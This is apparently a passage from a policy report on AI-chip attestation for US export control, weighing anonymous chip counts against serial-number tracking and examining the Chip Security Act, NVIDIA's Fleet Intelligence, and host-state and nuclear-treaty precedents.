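A fixed monthly reporting schedule hides maintenance gaps unless a chip is down for the whole month. Operators could submit statements at any time during the month, and the relays could release them all on the last day. In the football chat room, the month-long crowd was about 100 when it included only users who were never away for more than an hour, and about 200 when absences of up to a day were allowed. The schedule costs little money, but the overseer may learn of a missing chip a month late.

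Batching across operators mixes the statements of several companies before the overseer sees them. It works only if the companies contribute similar numbers of statements. Serjantov and Danezis point out that mixing a message with others gives it no anonymity if all the others come from one known sender. If one company supplies 9,900 of 10,000 statements, it can set its own aside and study the other 100. Batching also prevents the overseer from adding up each company's chips. The overseer could check a cap on a whole country's computing, but not whether one operator's sites exceed the American threshold.

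Disclosing fewer attributes increases the number of chips that match a statement. If the firmware version in the constructed example is equally common everywhere, leaving it out raises the number of matching chips in the country from 400 to 4,000. The overseer could still get a proof that the firmware is approved, but could no longer search old statements for a faulty build. Leaving out the country would hide the chip among 20,000 but make the statement useless for export control.

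A chip's model is the hardest attribute to withhold. The overseer needs at least a performance class to add up TPP, and a GPU's arithmetic can reveal its type anyway. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), small rounding differences identify the model of a GPU but not the individual chip. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang et al. (2025) told GPU types apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy when they had access to the AI model running on them. Without that access, their accuracy was at most three times that of random guessing.

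The last remedy is a minimum group size, which should be measured in companies. According to sdcTools' handbook chapter *Magnitude tabular data*, statistical agencies usually withhold any business survey total that covers fewer than three companies, because if a total covered two, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

Three companies may still be too few. With holdings of 360, 30 and 10 chips, the second company can subtract its 30 from the published total of 400 and estimate the largest company's holding at 370, within 3% of the actual number. Some agencies also withhold a total if what remains after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than a set percentage of the largest. Here 10 chips remain, or 2.8% of 360, so an agency with a 10% threshold would withhold the total. It may then have to withhold a second country's figure too, or readers could work out the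 first from the regional total.

These rules protect operators from readers of the published figures. Protecting them from the overseer too would require an independent intermediary to hold the statements and apply the rules. The overseer would then get no separate figure for a country with only one or two operators, even if it suspected smuggling there.

Holding statements back also makes reporting less reliable, and an overseer could mistake a withheld statement for a missing chip. Wolinsky and colleagues simulated a system that blocks a message if sending it would shrink the group of possible senders below a set size. Half of the pseudonyms in their data had been in use for at least a day, but when the system required at least 32 possible senders, half became unusable after about an hour.

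### Where anonymity is attainable

Hiding individual chips within a known company's fleet is realistic. A site with 1,000 H100s on the same firmware gives each chip almost ten bits of anonymity, and changing the basename each month limits how long the overseer can track any one of them. Relays and batching add little privacy because the overseer already knows who owns the chips. A single experimental GPU at the same site would still be identifiable.

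Hiding a chip's owner is realistic only if many companies of similar size use the same few chip models in the same country or region, and the overseer needs only a combined total. The companies' statements would also have to pass through relays on a common schedule. Even then, the chipmaker would know from its sales records which companies were in the group.

Better cryptography cannot hide whose chip is answering if a company owns most of a country's chips or is the first to install a new model, or if a government has the only large AI data centre in its territory. These owners can still hide which of their chips is answering and, with a property proof, its exact firmware.

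## Whether US export enforcement needs the identity of each chip

An operator can often hide which of its chips produced an attestation, but an export investigator may want to know which one it was. The United States controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, so its enforcement officials are among the overseers most likely to use attestation soon. How much it would hinder them if chips stayed anonymous depends on what their rules require them to check.

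### What the rules depend on

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether an exported AI chip has ended up in a forbidden country. As of 4 December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Scott had not previously signalled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The White House did not comment on them in November, and an industry group whose members include NVIDIA has opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten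 China’s access* (2026).

The two related bills have little to do with attestation. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access. The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.

The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. A later version, which Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would allow a year and a wider choice of methods. The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections, timed pings to a landmark, or a formal statement from a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips. The bill calls this statement an "attestation", although it involves no signature from a chip.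 The company would have to show that it continuously controls the chips, including their repair and disposal. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user.

The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026, which set the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, is in force. Its remote-access part applies only if the supplier knows that the data centre will exceed the threshold for customers headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. The five countries to which exports now need a licence are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

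NVIDIA says its new Fleet Intelligence requirement will let "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The requirement does not cover American cloud companies or foreign companies that buy GPUs for their own use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, notes that NVIDIA had previously opposed tighter controls.

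| Measure | Named chip | Number of chips | Place | Customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, Huizenga's version | Optional, in the department's record | Yes, if a company states that it can account for all its chips | Yes | No, though the record would include the end-user |
| November rule, remote access | No | Yes, as total TPP | No | Yes |
| November rule, five countries | No | Depends on the licence | Yes | Yes, because US-headquartered buyers are exempt |
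| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Yes | No | Yes | Only to decide which providers must use it |

Only NVIDIA's own requirement clearly depends on naming each chip.

### The case for names

Recent smuggling cases show how easily labels can mislead inspectors. Prosecutors alleged that one group staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. This appears to be the replica-server case that Avellar and Grunewald describe. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites $2.5 billion in smuggled chip sales.

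The Washington Examiner also reports that three people were charged with plotting to send China 600 restricted NVIDIA chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the 600 may be servers containing about 4,800 chips.

NVIDIA used to deny that such smuggling took place. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, Faisal reports.

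Anonymous signatures would have exposed the replicas just as well as signatures that identify each chip. Identification is more useful in the investigation that follows, where it helps trace the buyer. If each chip identified itself in a monthly report, investigators would also know roughly when a missing chip left its site, and could recognise it if it later reported from another operator's network. They could also tell whether the operator had replaced it with a different chip.

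Anonymous schemes can supply some of this once investigators have found the chip. If customs officers seize a working GPU whose firmware still accepts old basenames, the GPU can compute its pseudonym for each past month. Investigators can then search the overseer's records for these pseudonyms to find out when it last reported. Firmware that rejects old basenames protects an operator whose machines are stolen, but it would also prevent this search.

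To reduce noncompliance, CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and checking that it is there, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or trusted third parties. If each owner reported only on its own chips, a smuggler could fail to report, and earlier owners could say they were no longer responsible for the chip. The body has to know each chip's identity to match the chip to its intended site.

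In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the department's record of chips should be compulsory, since it would help current enforcement and could later help verify a treaty. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the argument about treaties is reasonable. If the department starts a record only after governments have agreed on a treaty, it will have to reconstruct years of sales and resales.

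### The case for totals

Much of the law concerns quantities or places. A data centre's total TPP does not depend on which individual chips contribute to it, and a company can state, without listing its chips, that it can account for all of them. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A chip could prove its country without revealing its serial number, within the limits of the location methods described earlier.

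When every chip on a licence responds, the Bureau learns nothing more from serial numbers than from an anonymous count. If some chips do not respond, the Bureau can send an inspector to read the serial numbers on site. The government would then identify chips only where there was a problem, and would not need a permanent record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services.

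The Bureau also has limited capacity to follow up individual chips. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act would require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would also have to write regulations, process licence applications and prepare reports to Congress, so they could not investigate every GPU that missed a report. They would have to choose which sites to inspect, and a shortfall in the number of chips reporting from a site is enough to make that choice.

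Inspections would need to follow quickly and without much warning. The bill describes site audits only as "periodic", and Rehman points out that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating objects beforehand. Such an operator could also borrow chips for the day.

### 360 missing chips

Suppose a licence covers 10,000 GB200 GPUs at one data centre, enough to fill about 139 racks, and 9,640 different chips report in January. The missing 360 have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, more than the threshold in the remote-access rule. Some are probably just broken, so suppose also that 2% of the chips, or 200, are out of service in an average month.

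If GPUs fail independently of one another, the number out of service will rarely differ from 200 by more than about 40, so 360 would be very suspicious. But a cooling leak can shut down a whole rack, and 360 GPUs are exactly five racks. If every failure took out a full rack, five or more racks would be down about one month in seven. The overseer can tell whether the missing chips are scattered or fill whole racks from a list of serial numbers, provided it knows which chips share a rack, but not from an anonymous count.

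Now suppose that 200 of the missing chips are under repair and that the operator has secretly sold the other 160.

If an anonymous count finds 9,640 chips at a site that should hold 10,000 licensed ones, at least 360 licensed chips are missing. More could be missing, because the count may include other chips the operator owns. If 100 of the 9,640 came from another supplier, 460 licensed chips would be missing. An operator with 9,640 licensed chips could hide the shortfall by adding 360 chips from elsewhere.

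Counting chips separately for each licence prevents an operator from hiding missing chips by substituting chips from elsewhere. When a chip joins, the issuer includes the licence number in its credential, and the chip reveals that number with each statement. The operator loses little privacy, since the overseer already knows who holds the licence. The overseer can detect substitute chips without knowing any serial numbers, which weakens one of the main arguments for identifying each chip.

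| Question | Anonymous count | Count per licence | Serial-number list |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many licensed chips did not report? | At least 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Which ones? | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Could chips from elsewhere hide the gap? | Yes | No | No |
| Are whole racks missing? | Unknown | Unknown | Known, with rack records |
| Are the same chips missing next month? | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
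| Has the operator sold them, or are they broken? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An overseer could learn whether the same chips stay missing by using a second basename for the whole quarter. Suppose repairs take a few weeks, so every broken chip still reports at least once between January and March. Each monthly count might be 9,640, but the quarterly count would reach 9,840. The 160 chips that never reported are the ones the operator sold. This method reduces privacy, because the overseer could link each chip's statements under the quarterly basename for three months.

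Replacing broken chips can inflate the count. If 50 chips report in January, then break, and NVIDIA replaces them in February, the quarterly count includes both the old chips and the new ones. It rises to 9,890, and only 110 chips seem to be missing. NVIDIA would therefore have to tell the overseer how many chips it had replaced under each licence. A serial-number list needs the same updates, but if NVIDIA forgot to send them, the overseer would notice 50 unfamiliar serial numbers. With only a count, the overseer would miss the error and underestimate how many chips were missing.

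Knowing the identity of each missing chip makes inspection much easier. An inspector who knows which 360 chips are missing can pick five of them at random and ask to see them, with a 95% chance of picking at least one that the operator has sold. An inspector who had to choose from all 10,000 chips would need to pick about 184 for the same chance.

If the count is short, the overseer can demand the identities of the missing chips. If the operator tried to hide its sales by listing 160 working chips as missing, the inspector could request the January pseudonyms of those chips before the month ended and find them already in the count.

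Claiming that a chip has broken is a better way to hide its diversion. A dead GPU cannot sign anything, so an overseer cannot use signatures to tell it from a replica with a copied label, even with a complete list of serial numbers. Requiring operators to return dead chips to NVIDIA for examination would address this better than identifying each chip would.

### Names released only after a failed check

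The single body that CSET recommends could know each chip's identity without routinely passing it to the government. That body, either NVIDIA or a certified third party, would collect statements that identify each chip, compare them with each licence, and tell the Bureau only how many chips were missing. If the shortfall exceeded an agreed allowance and the operator could not explain it within, say, two weeks, the body would give the Bureau the missing chips' serial numbers. In the example, the Bureau would learn 360 of the 10,000 serial numbers.

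An opening key divided among several authorities would help little here, because the missing chips have signed nothing that the key could open. The body needs a list of the chips that reported, or of those that renewed a monthly credential. If NVIDIA issued the credentials, it would already have the list of renewals.

Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would allow such an arrangement. The department could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and there has been reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The committee's version from March, which Rehman quotes, made these reports compulsory.

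Dorsey argues that the act preserves privacy because companies would have to report only potential diversions. However, Huizenga's version would also let the department require anyone involved in designing, selling, overseeing or distributing exported chips to provide the information it needs for its own record of locations and end-users. The department could use this power even if no chip had failed a check, so it could probably obtain the other 9,640 serial numbers too. Operators could rely on the arrangement only if Congress or the department limited the power to chips that had failed a check.

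The allowance is also hard to set. If it is zero, almost every large site will fail every month and the body will constantly release names. If it is 2%, an operator with 1% of its chips out of service can sell another 1% unnoticed. Across a million exported GPUs, that 1% would be 10,000 chips.

Because the body knows each chip's serial number, it could add a time limit for each chip. It might release the serial number of any chip that had not reported for three months, even at a site within its allowance. This would identify the sold chips and leave most of those under repair unnamed. The quarterly count can show that 160 chips never reported, but not which ones.

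NVIDIA knows who first bought each chip but may lose track after a resale, so new owners would have to register with whichever body kept the names. CSET proposes initially letting companies choose their own method of location verification, then having the Bureau decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. The allowance depends on how many chips are normally out of service, which could also be measured during that period.

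### The customer behind the chip

Neither the identity of each chip nor the total number of chips shows who is using them. In his opening statement, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the export controls. Attestation helps mainly against smuggling, since a GPU can correctly attest that it is at its declared site while a Chinese company uses it over the internet.

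The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule is intended to close this gap. A data centre's customer might be registered in Singapore and belong to a holding company elsewhere, whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. An overseer needs company registers, contracts and payment records to establish this. The rule also depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the transaction, which nobody can measure on a chip.

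A cloud provider could sign a statement about who owns its customers, and secure hardware could stop anyone from altering it. The statement would still be only as reliable as the provider's own checks, like a location label that an administrator typed in.

The need for a licence can also arise without any change to the chips. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule covers a later change in use, even if the party that now has the chips took no part in the original export. Suppose a Chinese company buys a Singaporean company that rents 400 GB200 GPUs, with a total TPP of 16 million. The data centre could now be above the threshold, even though the GPUs' serial numbers, firmware and locations have not changed.

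Data centres that already provided significant computing to such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. To find out whether they need one, they have to establish who ultimately owns each customer.

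## What cloud customers and host states have accepted

The United States can attach conditions to the chips its companies export, but operators and foreign governments decide whether to buy them on those terms. Their public statements are often negotiating positions, so what they have bought, installed or refused is better evidence of what they would accept. Nearly all of this evidence concerns monitoring that identifies each chip, because nobody has yet offered them an anonymous scheme.

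### China and the H20

The H20 is a Hopper GPU that NVIDIA slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US government let NVIDIA resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted NVIDIA to explain the chip's security risks and provide supporting material.

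According to TRT World (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and statements by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not name the experts, but it may have meant those Reuters interviewed that May, who agreed with Representative Foster that NVIDIA's products already contained much of the technology for tracking chips. Foster was then planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Remote shutdown was therefore a real American proposal, but this did not show that the H20 could already be shut down remotely.

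NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In August, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that its GPUs "should not" have such functions. But Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported on 5 August that a senior US official had confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to make chips easier to locate. A Chinese buyer who believed NVIDIA about the H20 therefore still had reason to worry about later chips and updates.

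NVIDIA also had no easy way to prove its denial, because outsiders cannot search its closed firmware for hidden functions.

A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out, but H20 sales never recovered. NVIDIA had sold about $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the US government began to require licences. NVIDIA sold about $50 million worth from August to October, after the US had allowed sales again. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

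Fear of tracking was at most one cause. The Chinese government wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and press reports in August said officials were discouraging purchases of the H20. The regulator's concern may have been sincere, a bargaining move, or both. A government with its own chip industry depends less on foreign chips, so it can more easily act on a suspicion it has not proved.

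### From optional software to a requirement

NVIDIA gave operators elsewhere a freer choice about monitoring when it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It described the product as "opt-in" and listed its uses as tracking power, utilisation, overheating, software settings and errors, but not smuggling. That month, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and that this software would also be optional.

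Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the service for catching failures and early warning signs, which is a maintenance benefit. According to NVIDIA, the service is free and the agent cannot change a server's settings. Operators can read the agent's source code or save samples of its output locally to see what it collects.

By 30 November 2026, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, enough to fill about 1,400 GB200 racks. By comparison, NVIDIA says its own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The announcement does not break down the 100,000 by owner, so some could be NVIDIA's.

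By then, some operators also had a commercial reason to join Fleet Intelligence. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners.

| Date | Who had to use Fleet Intelligence | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody | Keeping GPUs running |
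| May 2026 | Nobody | The same, plus integrity checks |
| 6 November 2026 (reported) | Southeast Asian providers seeking partner status | Monitoring where chips are |
| 30 November 2026 (announced) | Neoclouds outside the United States | Combating smuggling and diversion |

An early reaction to the last step came from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it". He was less happy about the export rules. He feared they could end up "vilifying an entire region" and would put customers who had already passed background checks through another layer of compliance.

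Rudometkin was agreeing to monitoring in exchange for chips. His answer does not show whether his customers would want monitoring if they could get the chips without it, or whether they would prefer a version that hid their chips' identities. He also sells servers, so the agent would run on other people's machines.

The new purpose changes what operators are agreeing to. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling, that NVIDIA is committed to sharing information with the US government, and that the company was investigating possible diversion by one of its customers, Megaspeed. An operator that installed the agent to find overheating GPUs is now sending its data to a company that investigates its own customers and has promised to help their regulator.

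### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association made two objections to the Chip Security Act in a March 2026 statement. The weaker one, that the required mechanisms might not be feasible, conflicts with what Foster says NVIDIA told him privately. Foster said the company never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

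The other objection is about trust. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), chief executive John Neuffer warned that rushing to require such features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a mandate would make American technology look as if the US government controlled it.

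The H20 dispute supports this objection, since the Chinese regulator cited the American proposals before Congress had passed any of them. But six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology argue that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which describes their letter. Both sides may have a financial interest, since the bill might bring work to tracking firms and reduce chipmakers' sales.

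The two sides may be thinking of different buyers. A bank choosing a cloud provider might welcome proof that the provider's GPUs are genuine and legally exported. A foreign ministry buying computers for its own use would worry more about a US agency knowing where they are. A scheme that hides the chip's identity and exact location would address part of the ministry's concern but would not remove the suspicion of a hidden shutdown function.

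### Gulf bargains and Southeast Asian licences

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia accepted American security conditions as part of larger bargains. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, the deal included a binding security assurance agreement the companies developed with both governments. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology. That November, the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs if they met security and reporting requirements.

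These states had money and other possible partners, so their agreement is better evidence of consent than a small cloud company's. They still depended on the United States for the best chips, and accepted conditions in return for a very large supply. The department did not say in its announcement whether the reports had to identify individual chips. The deals therefore show that a host state may accept foreign reporting requirements, but not how much detail it will agree to report.

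Malaysia and Singapore first responded to smuggling through their own laws. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that might have contained NVIDIA chips. Its government has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it won't tolerate companies using deception to evade them. In July 2025, Malaysia began to require a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin.

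Both governments acted against diversion but kept enforcement within their own institutions. They might therefore prefer a scheme in which a local authority holds the chips' identities and reports only a missing number to Washington. Giving that authority a share of an opening key would also fit this pattern better than sending every serial number to NVIDIA or the Bureau of Industry and Security.

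The US rule of November 2026 left cloud customers and host states less choice. A week later, Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, relayed a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server manufacturers had been told to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A data centre that has already paid for land, power and a building loses money every week its GPUs are delayed, so its owner may agree to almost any monitoring to get them.

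Buyers may accept monitoring only because they need the chips, so their consent is easier to judge once they have the chips or could get similar ones elsewhere. An operator that keeps optional monitoring running on machines it already owns probably finds it useful or harmless. If it enrols only machines that still need a licence, and unenrols them when it can, it has merely tolerated the monitoring. NVIDIA could measure this difference by counting how many machines are unenrolled by operators not subject to the requirement. Publishing that withdrawal rate would be more informative than publishing the total number of enrolled GPUs.

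### What nuclear rivals disclosed

Rival states have accepted intrusive checks when both sides were subject to them. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty in force from 2011 to February 2026, the United States and Russia gave a unique identifier to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty. The identifier was an ordinary serial number or a copy of it, which the owner applied using its own technology. The two governments exchanged lists of these numbers and notified each other when the weapons moved or changed status. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspection visits a year, during which inspectors could read the numbers.

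Under the treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host could cover them first to hide their design. In the terms used for chips, the two states disclosed each missile's identity and kept its configuration secret. Anonymous credentials on their own hide a chip's identity and disclose its configuration. If governments treat AI chips as they treated missiles, they may prefer a property proof from a named chip to an anonymous signature over a full list of measurements.

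The comparison is limited because the treaty covered hundreds of government-owned missiles and bombers on each side, while AI chips number in the millions and mostly belong to private companies. Somebody had to read a missile's serial number on the spot or write it in a notification, whereas a verifier can check a chip's attestation key over a network every day. The treaty also let each side inspect the other, but a Malaysian data centre that reports to Washington gets no American reports in return.

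Identifiers also did not protect the treaty from politics. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The Trilateral Initiative is closer to property-based attestation. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked out how inspectors could check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were built. A detector would measure the radiation from a closed container. An information barrier, made of shielding and simple electronics, would keep the measurement inside the equipment and release only a pass or fail for each agreed attribute. The attributes included whether the container held plutonium, whether that plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

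The host wanted to be sure that the equipment would not leak the measurement, and the inspectors wanted to be sure that the green light would not come on regardless of what was in the box. Each side had reason to distrust equipment built by the other, since the inspectors might suspect a false pass and the host might suspect a hidden transmitter. The remedy was to use simple equipment that both sides could examine, and to test it on known samples.

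Experts from the three parties built prototypes and drafted a model legal agreement, but neither government put any material under the system. Political interest had faded by 2002, so this outcome is not evidence that the equipment would have failed. The initiative also doesn't show that the governments would have accepted the equipment in use, because paying for years of research was a much smaller commitment than letting a foreign inspector rely on a green light at a weapons site.

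### A chip that both sides can inspect

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a 2025 proposal by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, would apply the idea of jointly inspected equipment to AI chips. A small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It would check them against agreed rules and could stop work that broke the rules. The chip and processor would sit inside an enclosure designed to detect tampering and disable the device. The design would be open, so that each state's engineers could search it for backdoors.

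FlexHEG would let an overseer and a host state check the design themselves instead of trusting NVIDIA. Its guarantee processor could also be set to reject any rule change not signed by several governments, for example both the United States and China, so that no single government could add a rule.

This directly answers the question that NVIDIA could not settle in the H20 dispute, but a processor that can stop forbidden work is a shutdown mechanism, which is what the Chinese regulator complained about. Beijing's acceptance would have to depend on who controls the mechanism. A FlexHEG that only signed reports and could not stop anything would be easier to accept, though it would leave enforcement to inspectors and governments.

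Publishing a design also does not show that the factory followed it. States could choose finished chips at random, cut them open and compare them with the design. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. But the sample could easily miss a few altered chips sent to one chosen data centre, and a small change among billions of transistors is hard to find. Cankaya's doubt that rival states would ever trust the same digital chip therefore still applies, though a small, simple guarantee processor would be easier to examine than a whole GPU.

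### Whether monitoring can grow unnoticed

Operators and host states may also object that monitoring which respects their privacy today will not do so later. They can point to Fleet Intelligence, which went from an optional maintenance tool to a requirement for many foreign providers in under a year, and whose purpose changed. The law could become stricter too, since Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America.

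Supporters of private attestation can reply that a technical limit makes such changes visible. Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips that report every month from January to June, and in July the US government decides to trace individual chips between owners. If the reports contain serial numbers, the government can search the 6,000 existing records without telling anyone. If they contain monthly pseudonyms, it cannot link those records across months. To trace chips from July onward, the overseer would have to announce a basename that stays the same from month to month, and if the firmware rejects such basenames, NVIDIA would first have to release an update. Operators could see both changes.

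This reply is strong for information that nobody has collected. It is much weaker for information or keys that somebody already holds.

| Change | Would operators notice? | Could cryptography prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| More operators have to join | Yes, from the new terms | No |
| The agent collects new data | Yes, if they compare versions of its code | Only for data that needs the chip's cooperation |
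| NVIDIA passes on data it already has | Perhaps never | No |
| Holders of an opening key use it for a new purpose | Perhaps never | No, if enough of them agree |
| The overseer links chips from month to month | Yes, if basenames are public and the firmware enforces their format | Yes, until the firmware changes |

Even if providers can see a change, they may not be able to refuse it. A Malaysian provider might read the new firmware's release notes, understand exactly what it reveals, and install it anyway because the next shipment of GPUs depends on it. Critics of Google's browser attestation similarly doubted whether its holdback would survive commercial pressure.

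Requiring several governments to sign each update would protect dependent states more than visibility alone, as long as their own signature was among those required. Visibility alone mainly helps parties that can already stop buying or cooperating, such as a rival state. A small operator could see an update but not prevent it.

### Customers, allied hosts and rivals

Cloud customers will probably accept attestation that does not expose their work. They already rent machines at Amazon whose attestation reports carry AMD's provider-issued key. Most customers do not choose what their provider sends NVIDIA, so Fleet Intelligence's enrolment figures are weak evidence of what they want. The greatest risk to customers comes from utilisation and power readings, which an anonymous chip signature would not hide. To gain their consent, a provider could send an overseer only the attestation and keep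 the telemetry to itself, or let customers see every field that leaves the server.

The Gulf agreements suggest that allied host states will accept reporting when it comes with a large and dependable supply of chips. Malaysia and Singapore have shown they are willing to act against smuggling under their own laws. They would have more reason to support a scheme if a domestic authority could check the results and had to approve any wider use. Without such a role, they may still comply, but they could stop as soon as another supplier offered comparable chips.

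A rival state is unlikely to accept an arrangement where an American company holds the keys, writes the closed firmware and reports to Washington, even if the signatures are anonymous. Judging by the nuclear treaties, it might accept extensive disclosure, including serial numbers, if an agreement gave it the same rights over the other side's chips. It would also want equipment that its own engineers had examined. No rival has accepted such equipment for AI chips, and the closest nuclear precedent ended before anyone used it.
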